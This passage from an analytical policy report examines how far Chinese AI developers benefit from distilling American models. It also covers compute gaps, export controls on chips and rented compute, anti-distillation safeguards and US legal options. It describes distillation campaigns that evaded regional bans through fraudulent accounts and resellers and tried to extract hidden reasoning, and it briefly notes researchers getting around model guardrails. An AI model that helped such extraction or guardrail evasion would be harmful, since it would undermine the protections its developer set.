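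A more useful question is how much worse a Chinese model would be, or how much later it would be released, if its developer had no access to American outputs and used the best available substitutes. The developer could pay people to write examples, use an open-weight model as the teacher, or have its own model attempt each problem many times and train on the successes.

### Estimates of the benefit

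Epoch AI has made one of the few attempts to quantify the benefit of distillation. It estimates that leading Chinese and open-model companies have around a tenth of the compute of the frontier companies, and makes what it calls a weak guess that distillation narrows this gap several times but not tenfold. If distillation made compute go three times as far, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute could do about as well as one with three-tenths. That would help a lot, but the leader would still have an effective advantage of more than threefold.

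The evidence behind the guess is thin. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen models, the distilled models did as well on graduate-level science questions as models with several times more pretraining compute. On competition mathematics, they matched models with a hundred or more times as much. Epoch AI distrusts results that differ so much between two benchmarks, so it looked for broader comparisons. Olmo 3, an open American model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation in that case.

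Epoch AI also estimates that MiniMax could have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude, or around 7,700 tokens for each of its 13 million exchanges. At the same rate, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion and DeepSeek a little over 1 billion. By comparison, distilling R1 takes about 4 billion. MiniMax's data would be a very large amount for post-training, and Epoch AI agrees with Lambert that this much could meaningfully improve a model at that stage.

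DeepSeek's models are among the strongest in China, but it had about one exchange with Claude for every 87 of MiniMax's. Sokhansanj argues from this small total that DeepSeek's distillation may have been no more than what other AI companies do. Similarly, Zhipu's GLM models were among the best open-weight models this year, though Zhipu is not among the four developers in Anthropic's figures. If the number of exchanges with Claude largely determined quality, the ranking of Chinese developers should look quite different.

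This argument has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic counted only what it detected on its own service, and DeepSeek may have preferred OpenAI's models, since OpenAI's complaint was specifically about DeepSeek. Second, a small number of exchanges can be valuable if a developer chooses them well. Some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, and DeepSeek had trained R1's reward model for helpfulness on only 66,000 comparisons. Lambert still thinks DeepSeek's exchanges were too few to have much effect, and guesses that it used them to get an internal model started or for a minor experiment.

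The timing also doesn't fit a simple story in which more distillation means a smaller gap. By SCSP's approximate readings of Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023 and by only 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 the lead had grown to about 9 points. Anthropic said a few months later that the distillation campaigns were growing in intensity, so the gap apparently widened while distillation was increasing. The American companies may have sped up, and the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and warns that benchmark scores can't separate them from gains due to distillation.

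Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, rates the benefit of distillation higher than most. In a July essay quoted by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, he argued that it lets China build much better models than its supply of chips would ordinarily allow. He thinks it can bring Chinese models "within a few months of the US frontier", but not level with it. Most measurements show roughly that gap, so his view implies that Chinese developers would be noticeably further back without distillation. Epoch AI's guess also suggests this, though it concerns compute and gives no figure in months.

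*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, a post by a developer at Zyphra, argues that the effect is much smaller and that cutting off access wouldn't hamper Chinese companies much. American developers pay data companies such as Scale and Surge for solutions written by experts in medicine, finance and mathematics. The post argues that this is in effect distilling from people, and that Chinese developers distil from American models instead because it is cheaper. It adds that China has plenty of experts who could do the same work. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* agrees that losing access would be a temporary setback. It predicts that independent companies would suffer most, because large technology companies such as Xiaomi and ByteDance have valuable data of their own.

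Lambert expects the benefit of distillation to keep shrinking. A few years ago, much of the improvement from post-training came from training on examples, but a growing share now comes from reinforcement learning. The strongest model is also often not the best teacher, and developers of fully open models have had trouble improving their results by switching to stronger teachers. He thinks distillation helps most in subjects that are new to the model being trained. American models are far ahead on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, and a few answers from one of these models could help a Chinese model begin to improve. Lambert and the Zyphra developer both work on open models, which a crackdown on distillation could harm, but they also have direct experience with distillation.

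Wildeford and Bearman, who support sanctions, concede that the size of the transfer is "unclear and disputed". Another model's outputs can interact unpredictably with a developer's existing training and do not always improve the result. Wildeford and Bearman still worry that distillation makes China look more capable of independent progress than it is. They compare this to the Cold War "missile gap", when American policymakers wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States.

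Distillation probably saves Chinese developers a good deal of money and some months of work, mainly in post-training, and saves smaller companies the most. It is unlikely to be the main reason they are close to the frontier. Toner reached much the same conclusion in her Senate testimony.

### Distillation between American companies

American developers train on one another's outputs too. During his court case against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Elon Musk acknowledged that his company xAI had done at least some distillation of OpenAI's models. He added that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies", as Sokhansanj reports. Musk's admission about xAI is credible because it was embarrassing for his own company, but his claim about other companies is less reliable because it also served as an excuse.

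Kratsios accepts that legitimate distillation is a "vital part" of producing open models, but objects to covert distillation on an industrial scale. A student model learns the same things from an answer whether or not its developer had permission to collect it, though the distinction is reasonable in law and policy. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, written from an investor's point of view, describes a cycle in which Western companies develop frontier capabilities, some of these pass into Chinese models, and other Western companies build on those models because they are cheap and adaptable.

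American companies behind the frontier can buy access to the models that Chinese developers might distill, but comparing the two groups can't show how much distillation helps unless we know what went into each model. In early December, Amazon's Ergo was almost twice as many days behind the best closed models as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, even though Amazon is much richer. Moonshot may have better researchers, or it may have trained on outputs that Amazon, which has more to fear from an American court, did not use.

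### What evidence would settle it

The most direct test of distillation's effect would be to train the same model with and without another company's outputs. DeepSeek came fairly close with R1-Zero, which it trained from the same base model as R1 but without worked examples. R1-Zero did almost as well as R1 on competition mathematics. But most of R1's examples came from DeepSeek's own models, and the base model had already been trained on web pages containing some answers from OpenAI's models. The comparison is therefore little help in estimating how much DeepSeek gained from American models' outputs.

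That contamination is difficult to avoid. Microsoft recently set out to train a model to reason from scratch, but the Zyphra developer doubts that the company could have removed every reasoning trace from its training text, because the internet is now full of them. An experimenter could use only web pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the model would then know nothing more recent.

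The version without a teacher would also need a substitute for the distilled examples at the same cost, such as human-written answers or filtered attempts by the model itself. Otherwise the test would measure the value of having examples at all. The experimenter would then continue reinforcement learning for a long time in both versions and test them at intervals. If the version without a teacher caught up, distillation would have saved time and compute without raising the level the model could eventually reach. The final tests should be private, because a distilled model can do well on familiar benchmarks and poorly elsewhere.

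Few outsiders could afford to do this with a trillion-weight model. Outsiders could start by repeating the post-training of Olmo, whose developers publish their data and code, with the distilled examples replaced. The study that Sokhansanj wants from CAISI could also examine whether open-weight models that anyone can already download would provide the same benefit as Claude or GPT. If so, blocking access to the American services would achieve little.

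Anthropic could contribute evidence without training a model. It knows which skills each developer's requests targeted and when, so it could check whether MiniMax's next model improved more at coding with tools than at subjects MiniMax had not asked Claude about. A greater improvement in coding could have other causes, though, because a developer presumably collects data for the skills it is also working hardest to improve by other means.

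A sudden loss of access would help show how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation if nothing else changed at the same time. That has not happened so far. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might slip up to nine months behind, but Chinese developers were facing chip export controls as well as a crackdown on distillation.

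## If methods spread, does computing power keep the leader ahead?

Epoch AI estimates that the leading Chinese developers have about a tenth of the compute of the leading American companies, and distillation probably makes up for only part of that gap. How much the remaining gap holds them back depends on whether the best models are better because of compute or because of methods.

### How much of a model's performance comes from compute

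Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and used this equation to separate four influences on each score:

ln(*y* ÷ (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(*c*) + δ + ν + ε.

The model's score, adjusted for guessing, is *y*, and the left side is its log-odds, which are 0 for a score of 50 per cent and about 1.7 for 85 per cent. The constant β₀ sets the starting level. The training compute, *c*, is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens in the training text, and β is the benefit of ten times as much compute. The term δ depends only on when the model came out, so it captures methods that the whole field had adopted by then. The term ν, the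 "secret sauce", depends only on who made the model and could reflect private data, unpublished methods or better engineering. The remainder, ε, is specific to the individual model.

Mertens and colleagues estimated that β, the increase in a model's log-odds from using ten times as much compute, was 0.789. A model that scored 50 per cent would therefore score 69 per cent with ten times the compute, if nothing else changed. Dividing another effect on log-odds by β gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have the same effect. Models from the last third of the period had log-odds 0.692 higher than comparable models from the first third. Since 10^(0.692 ÷ 0.789) is 7.5, shared progress had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute.

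By the same calculation, Microsoft used compute 60.5 times as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. The DeepSeek estimate is so imprecise that the company may have had no advantage. Among individual models, even after accounting for who made them and when, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

These differences are large, but compute grew far more at the frontier. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best model of the last period, used roughly 5,000 times as much compute as Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best of the first. The table divides the change in log-odds between those two models into its parts, and does the same for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15 per cent. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

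| Source of the change | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |

Compute alone would have raised the best score by more than it actually rose. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90 per cent of frontier performance to compute, and conclude that no company or country is likely to stay dominant without superior access to it.

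That share could be too high for several reasons. Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models because their data do not cover the compute a model uses while answering. Adding those models lowered the estimated contribution of scale to frontier progress, though compute was still the largest influence. Mertens and colleagues also relied on outside estimates of the compute behind the big closed models. They call these estimates very uncertain, but they found the same pattern without them. Among the 61 largest models from major developers, ten times the compute raised the log-odds by only 0.467. At that rate, the 5,000-fold increase would account for about 1.7 of the 2.5 points, still most of the gain. On a set of hard mathematics problems, compute's share was 73 to 75 per cent.

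The developer effects are also hard to interpret because the formula for compute counts only a model's own training, not the training of any teacher model it learned from. If a developer distils a competitor's model, some of its developer effect comes from the competitor's compute.

A bigger problem for this question is that the study explains how the best models improved over two years in which compute grew enormously, whereas a leader and its closest follower have much more similar amounts of compute. A company evidently can't reach the frontier without a great deal of compute, but having the most doesn't guarantee first place. For example, Epoch AI suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were inefficient for their size.

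### Why compute also produces methods

Developers need compute to find out which methods work. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use most of their compute for experiments. Many of these test whether an idea that helps a small model still helps a large one, as Moonshot's trial of the Muon optimiser did.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reconstruct how training became more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain that an earlier study had put at 22,000-fold. They replaced the modern components of a small transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most components made less than a twofold difference, and together these improvements came to less than tenfold.

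Two other changes mattered much more, and became more valuable as training runs grew. The first was the move from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one word at a time, to the transformer. In the experiments, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at reaching a better one. If that trend continued up to the training budgets of 2023, the transformer would have been 352 times as efficient. The second was DeepMind's 2022 correction to OpenAI's scaling laws, which increased efficiency by a further factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct to these two changes, measured on a logarithmic scale.

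A company with little compute might therefore test a method as important as the transformer on a small model, see a modest improvement and drop the idea. Gundlach and colleagues warn that limits on compute from energy shortages or regulation could slow the discovery of methods as well as their use. But their largest transformer had 29 million weights, so the figure of 352 is a long extrapolation, and a small error in the measured trend would change it a lot. They also did not study reasoning models, though they cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

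A follower that can read about a new method does not have to discover it. A method that works better at scale still helps big developers more, but only when each developer is compared with what it could have done without the method. Once everyone uses transformers, a company that had a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth.

### Can a follower with a tenth of the compute catch up?

Epoch AI considered whether a follower with less compute could make up the deficit by inventing better methods or copying the leader's. If a method doubles everyone's efficiency, a tenfold gap remains tenfold, so either approach has to help the follower more than the leader. Even well-known developers can have a large deficit. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

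The follower has one advantage in finding new methods, which is that it loses less when a training run fails. A leader whose runs are many times larger may therefore stick to methods it trusts while the follower takes risks. But the leader can run more experiments, test ideas at a larger scale and pay researchers more. Epoch AI thinks companies with a lot of compute are, if anything, likely to find new methods faster.

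Copying saves the follower much of the cost of research, and Epoch AI considers that cost the main reason AI companies are not yet profitable. But the leader can copy too, and it keeps improving while the follower trains. Epoch AI doubts that copying comes close to offsetting a tenfold deficit in computing power. It thinks a follower with that deficit probably can't compete at the frontier even if it also uses distillation, but it doesn't rule out that one could, particularly after a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

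The deficit is easier to judge in months. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) collects historical growth rates for the largest models. Each year, developers spent about 3.57 times as much on training as the year before, a dollar bought 1.4 times as much computation, and better algorithms made each calculation 2.8 times as effective. Together, these increased effective compute 14-fold a year. At that rate, the leader had a tenth of its present effective compute ten and a half months ago. A follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute should therefore be about ten and a half months behind, and one with a third of the compute about five.

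Most measurements put the best open-weight models two to six months behind. Followers must be making up a good part of a tenfold compute deficit, perhaps by distilling, being more efficient or putting a larger share of their compute into their best model. The historical growth rates may also be out of date. Either way, a large advantage in compute has recently kept the American companies only months ahead.

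### Why smaller developers might catch up anyway

The compute needed for any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the training compute used for the smallest model that scored at least 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold over the period they studied. When small developers are included, it fell about 8,000-fold. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the 50-fold fall. A follower that wants only the abilities the leader had a year or two ago can therefore get them with far fewer chips than the leader used.

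Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson go further and argue that developers with small budgets will eventually come close to the best models. They start from a version of DeepMind's scaling law,

*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where *C* is the effective compute and *L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. No amount of compute can remove the last 1.7. Suppose two developers each spend $1,000 on a model. From then on the follower always spends $1,000, while the leader multiplies its budget by 3.57 every year. Both get the same improvements in chips and algorithms.

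| Years later | Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 336,000 | 0.09 |
| 15 | 195 million | 0.03 |

The difference in loss peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even as the difference in compute becomes enormous, because both models are approaching the same minimum loss.

This result depends on the choice of measure, according to *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also worked on. On any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, a developer whose compute grows more slowly eventually catches up. On a measure with no ceiling, the gap generally closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log(log *C*), which is extremely slow.

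The length of task that a model can complete has no upper limit. If a model makes a mistake on a share ε of its steps and cannot recover, it has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69 ÷ ε steps. In this invented example, both developers cut their error rates tenfold between two dates.

| | Error rate per step | Success on 20-step tasks | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower, first date | 1% | 82% | 69 |
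| Leader, first date | 0.1% | 98% | 693 |
| Follower, second date | 0.1% | 98% | 693 |
| Leader, second date | 0.01% | 99.8% | 6,931 |

By the second date, an engineer who gives the models 20-step tasks and checks the results will hardly notice a difference between them, but one who wants a model to work alone for as long as possible will find that the leader's still manages ten times as many steps.

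Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training compute. By the same scaling law, a developer with ten times a rival's compute could complete tasks only about 40 per cent longer than the rival's. Mozilla estimates a gap of the same order between closed and open models, with closed models' time horizons 74 per cent longer.

The policy implications depend on which kind of measure describes the ability that worries a government. If a model is dangerous once it can reliably guide a novice through making a weapon, further improvement may matter little, and restricting a rival's chips only delays the danger. If the concern is how many targets a model can attack or how quickly it can adapt to defenders, a lead in compute could matter indefinitely. Fogelson and colleagues expect a mixture of the two.

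Their proofs concern the long run and don't establish how many years convergence takes. The gap can grow before it shrinks, as in the $1,000 example. Followers catch up only because they share in the field's progress, so convergence will take longer if the leading companies keep more of their methods secret. It should still happen eventually unless shared progress stops completely.

A shortage of chips may also push followers to use them more efficiently. DeepSeek's latent attention saves memory, which is most valuable to a company without enough of it. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) argues that constraints on the industry, along with Beijing's priorities, have led Chinese developers to compete on things other than having the most capable model. Mertens and colleagues found that developers of smaller models tended to use compute more efficiently, but the estimate was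 too imprecise to be statistically significant. Once followers publish a saving, the leader can apply it to many more chips. Liang still called the lack of advanced chips DeepSeek's main problem.

### How much compute American controls keep from China

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but it has not steadily tightened the restrictions. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on chips such as Nvidia's H200. Before then, officials would by default refuse a licence to export these chips to China. Under the new rule (Federal Register, 2026), they consider applications case by case if the exporter meets certain conditions.

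Some chips reach China illegally. Prosecutors have brought a $2.5 billion case over Supermicro servers, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) describes an investigation in Singapore involving Nvidia chips. House Democrats are asking whether American officials mishandled it. Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips, so estimates of China's total compute are uncertain.

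Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which until recently was often legal. They had access to the equivalent of about one million Nvidia H100s through foreign cloud services this year, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade-press article based on reporting by the *South China Morning Post*. The article gives a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027. By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s.

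On 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department rule restricting this rental took effect. The department's export-control bureau says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around the chip controls through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Anyone exporting or transferring advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to a company that is headquartered in China or has a parent company there, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

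"Significant" means more than 12 million units of a standard measure of processing performance. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of the number in a large AI data centre. An operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across several sites that work as one system. The rule also covers a data centre that starts serving Chinese companies after it has received its chips. Operators already providing this much compute have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence to continue.

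Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the US government sees a risk of diversion. American-owned data centres there can be exempt. The White House says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

The rule is limited because it depends on what the exporter knows, and a customer can hide its ownership. It also covers compute for Chinese companies, not the use of Chinese models, so it may not stop a Brazilian company from running Kimi on its own Nvidia chips. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Such hosting doesn't give Moonshot chips for training, but it can bring the company users.

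The same rule formally abolished most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export classification for model weights. The Trump administration had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. It has therefore tightened control over rented chips while removing a control, never enforced, on model weights, which are much easier to move than chips. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), Rhodium Group describes American policy as caught between making deals with China and strictly enforcing the controls, and thinks a middle course is more likely than either.

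If renting becomes harder, Chinese developers will depend more on chips made in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They identified the cooling units on its buildings in satellite photographs and used the amount of heat these could remove to calculate that the AI buildings could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips were probably inside. The operating buildings appeared to have the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000.

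The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power as Horinger. Horinger has plenty of electricity, but its 910C chips each do only about three-quarters of the work of an Nvidia H100. Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips each do two and a half times as much as an H100. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028, and they found only two other Chinese sites that might match or slightly exceed Horinger.

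Comparing the largest sites helps show who can do the largest training runs in one place, but a country can also have many smaller sites. The gap in chip production is even wider. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, combine the number of chips each company makes with their performance and find that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. They expect Huawei's chips to improve substantially, but think export controls will probably keep it from catching up by 2030. Nvidia sells to the whole world, so this figure overstates the difference between US and Chinese supplies of compute.

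Huawei's chips are already useful for serving customers. In December 2026, TechNode reported that DeepSeek said Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. That doesn't show that DeepSeek can train a frontier model on them, but serving customers on Huawei chips frees Nvidia chips for training and experiments.

Chinese developers would probably still have less compute even if the United States lifted its controls. Brookings points out that they have less capital as well as fewer chips. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

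## Does restricting access to a leading model preserve the lead?

Chip controls limit the computing power a follower can use, while access restrictions limit what it can learn from the leader's models. So far, companies themselves have imposed most of the access restrictions. In July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead over China at six to nine months and said it could have been "a year to 18 months" if Chinese companies had not distilled American models (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026). By those figures, preventing all distillation would have roughly doubled the lead. Anthropic has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Chhabra's estimate of the current lead is longer than most published measurements.

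### What each measure withholds

Some restrictions turn away particular customers, some limit what every customer sees, and some keep a model off the market.

| Measure | What it withholds | From whom | What rivals can still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans by region and ownership | All use of the model | Customers in China and the companies they own | Access through false accounts and resellers |
| Identity checks | All use | People who won't prove who they are | Answers that genuine customers pass on |
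| Hidden or summarised reasoning | The full reasoning trace | Every customer | Answers and summaries |
| Anthropic's safeguards of autumn 2026 | Ways of getting at the hidden reasoning | Mainly accounts that behave like distillers | Answers, summaries, other companies' models |
| Release to selected partners | All use | Everyone else | Other companies' public models |
| Staggered release | All use, for a fixed period | Everyone except the government | Everything sold to the public, but later |
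| Internal use only | All use | Everyone outside the company | Whatever they can steal |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by companies based in China or another country where it doesn't sell Claude. A subsidiary in Singapore would lose access under this rule if it disclosed its owners, but it could hide them. In February 2026 Anthropic reported roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts, all of which broke its regional restrictions. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says one network of resellers ran 20,000 of them. Identity checks make false accounts more expensive to open, but resellers have a reason to pay because they earn more when they sell more access.

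Companies also hide most of their models' reasoning from all customers. Anthropic has tested how much this handicaps a student model, which is trained on another model's output, as 许 describes in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial press. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to fix, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. The second student failed on 44 per cent more problems than the first, but still fixed about seven in ten.

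In October 2026 Anthropic described stronger protections for its models' hidden reasoning. It limits how customers can reuse that reasoning, blocks attempts to obtain it, and tightens usage limits for accounts that keep trying. It has closed tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they started. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that distillers now harvest 90 to 99 per cent less data. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes a narrower claim, which covers only "reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", so ordinary answers may have leaked as much as before. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it detects.

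The usefulness of the data also does not fall in proportion to the amount lost. If a campaign as large as MiniMax's lost 90 per cent of its estimated 100 billion tokens, it would still collect 10 billion, more than the roughly 4 billion needed to distil DeepSeek's R1. If it lost 99 per cent, it would collect 1 billion, which might not be enough. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's figure for MiniMax is not limited to reasoning. Academic tests of technical defences, including those by Allouah and colleagues, suggest that strong distillation is still difficult to stop.

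Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected partners. Zhipu could not buy access, yet five months later Fasano and colleagues likened its GLM-5.3 to Mythos Preview in cybersecurity. Anthropic says that Zhipu distilled the cyber capabilities of leading American models. Mythos Preview was not the only model Zhipu could have learned from, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on sale since April, had made a similar jump in those skills. Withholding a model protects a company's lead in a skill only until a competitor sells a model that has the same skill.

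The American government has so far mostly asked for early access to frontier models rather than required it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a framework for federal agencies to use a frontier model for up to 30 days before its public release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

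Mills, writing for a small news site, also reports that the Commerce Department took one compulsory measure that month, telling Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models after researchers found ways around their safety guardrails. Mills calls this the first direct use of American export controls on model weights. If the report is right, the measure did not keep Fable from the public for long, since Fable 5 came out on 9 June and was Anthropic's most powerful public model in late July. The American AI Security Act, a bill introduced in September, would bring in mandatory requirements.

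Some people want the government to delay releases for longer. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (2026), Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, proposes placing Pentagon staff inside AI companies to spot major advances early. The military would then negotiate exclusive use of the new models, sometimes months before their public launch. Elbaum accepts that a rival trying to copy a model could send it hundreds of thousands of requests within days of the launch. But he points out that companies replace their best models every four to six months, so the United States would be launching the next generation by the time the rival finished its copy.

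If the government delayed every model's public release by three months, followers would always learn from models three months older than the ones they learn from now. This would probably set them back by less than three months, because they also advance through their own research and published methods. Elbaum's plan also depends on the military using each model before its public release, and he thinks the military's testing is already struggling to keep up with new models.

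Keeping a model entirely for internal use stops distillation but not theft, and the company has to pay for the model without any sales.

### Why the law fits distillation poorly

Sokhansanj finds that American intellectual property law mostly doesn't cover distillation, though officials in Washington often call it theft. Copyright could protect a model's code, but a distiller sees only the model's answers. American law doesn't recognise an AI system as an author, so it protects an answer only if a person contributed enough to it. Patents are no more useful, because a distiller can collect answers without using a patented method. The leading companies haven't accused distillers of patent infringement.

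Trade-secret law protects information only if its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. Anyone with an account can get a model's ordinary answers, so they are hard to call secret. The companies' best argument is that someone with thousands of coordinated accounts can learn far more than a normal customer. In *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a federal appeals court let a trade-secret claim over the mass copying of online life-insurance quotes proceed. But that case involved a private database and allegations of copied software code, and Sokhansanj doubts that the ruling would help an AI company.

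He wrote in July that the case would be different if distillers had obtained full hidden reasoning, and that there was no evidence they had. But in September OpenAI accused users linked to Moonshot of trying to extract its models' reasoning, and Anthropic's October figures imply that distillers had been obtaining Claude's reasoning. Hiding reasoning and blocking attempts to extract it may also improve a company's legal position, because the company can then more plausibly call the reasoning a secret. IAPS thinks a model's capabilities, taken together, might also count as a trade secret, but acknowledges that this would be a novel reading of the law.

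The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, looks more promising. Breaking a company's terms of service generally doesn't violate the act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people who are allowed to see information don't break this law just by using it for a forbidden purpose. A company has a stronger case if it has closed a rival's accounts and the rival returns under false names. Sokhansanj cites *United States v. Cuomo*, in which an appeals court upheld the convictions of people who used others' credentials to get through the login on a public state website.

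American prosecutors can do little to people who stay in China, whatever the charge. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that neither computer-fraud law nor trade-secret law is likely to be enough against large state-linked campaigns. Congress has therefore turned to sanctions. Republican Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously that month.

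The bill would have the Secretary of State identify foreign organisations that are extracting the capabilities of closed American models and publish a list of them, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorses it. The government could then freeze their assets or put them on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to them. The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when Hansen was still urging the federal government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026). It will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. In October, members of both parties proposed a separate, milder bill that would have NIST, the federal standards institute, develop guidance on distillation attacks, as Johnson reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026).

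The government could impose some sanctions without a new law. IAPS notes that officials can add a company to the Entity List if they have reasonable cause to believe it is acting against American national security. The company's suppliers would then need licences, which officials would normally refuse. A 2022 law on trade-secret theft also requires the president to impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions on foreigners responsible for serious cases. The government first used that law in February 2026, but applying it to distillation would depend on the novel reading of trade secrets.

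IAPS argues that Chinese developers knowingly broke the rules because the expected penalty was trivial compared with the value of the data. Sanctions would raise the penalty, but a sanctioned company could still send requests through a reseller, and it would have less reason to follow the rules after losing its legal business with America. Sokhansanj thinks sanctions may work better as punishment or as a foreign policy tool than as a way to stop distillation.

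### Have the restrictions slowed anyone down?

On 26 November 2026 Reuters reported, citing anonymous sources, that American restrictions were slowing two Chinese developers (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Business Times, 2026). Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had not done so. One source said this was partly because safeguards against distillation were becoming more effective. Someone familiar with Moonshot said the safeguards had slowed its work too, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026).

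Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all the computing power it rents abroad. That loss has not occurred, and because the forecast is about access to chips, it provides no evidence about safeguards against distillation.

The only evidence that safeguards delayed GLM-5.5 is one person's statement that they were part of the reason. Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, and the source attributed a possible further slip into 2027 to the new American rule on rented chips. Safeguards would therefore explain part of a delay of a month or two.

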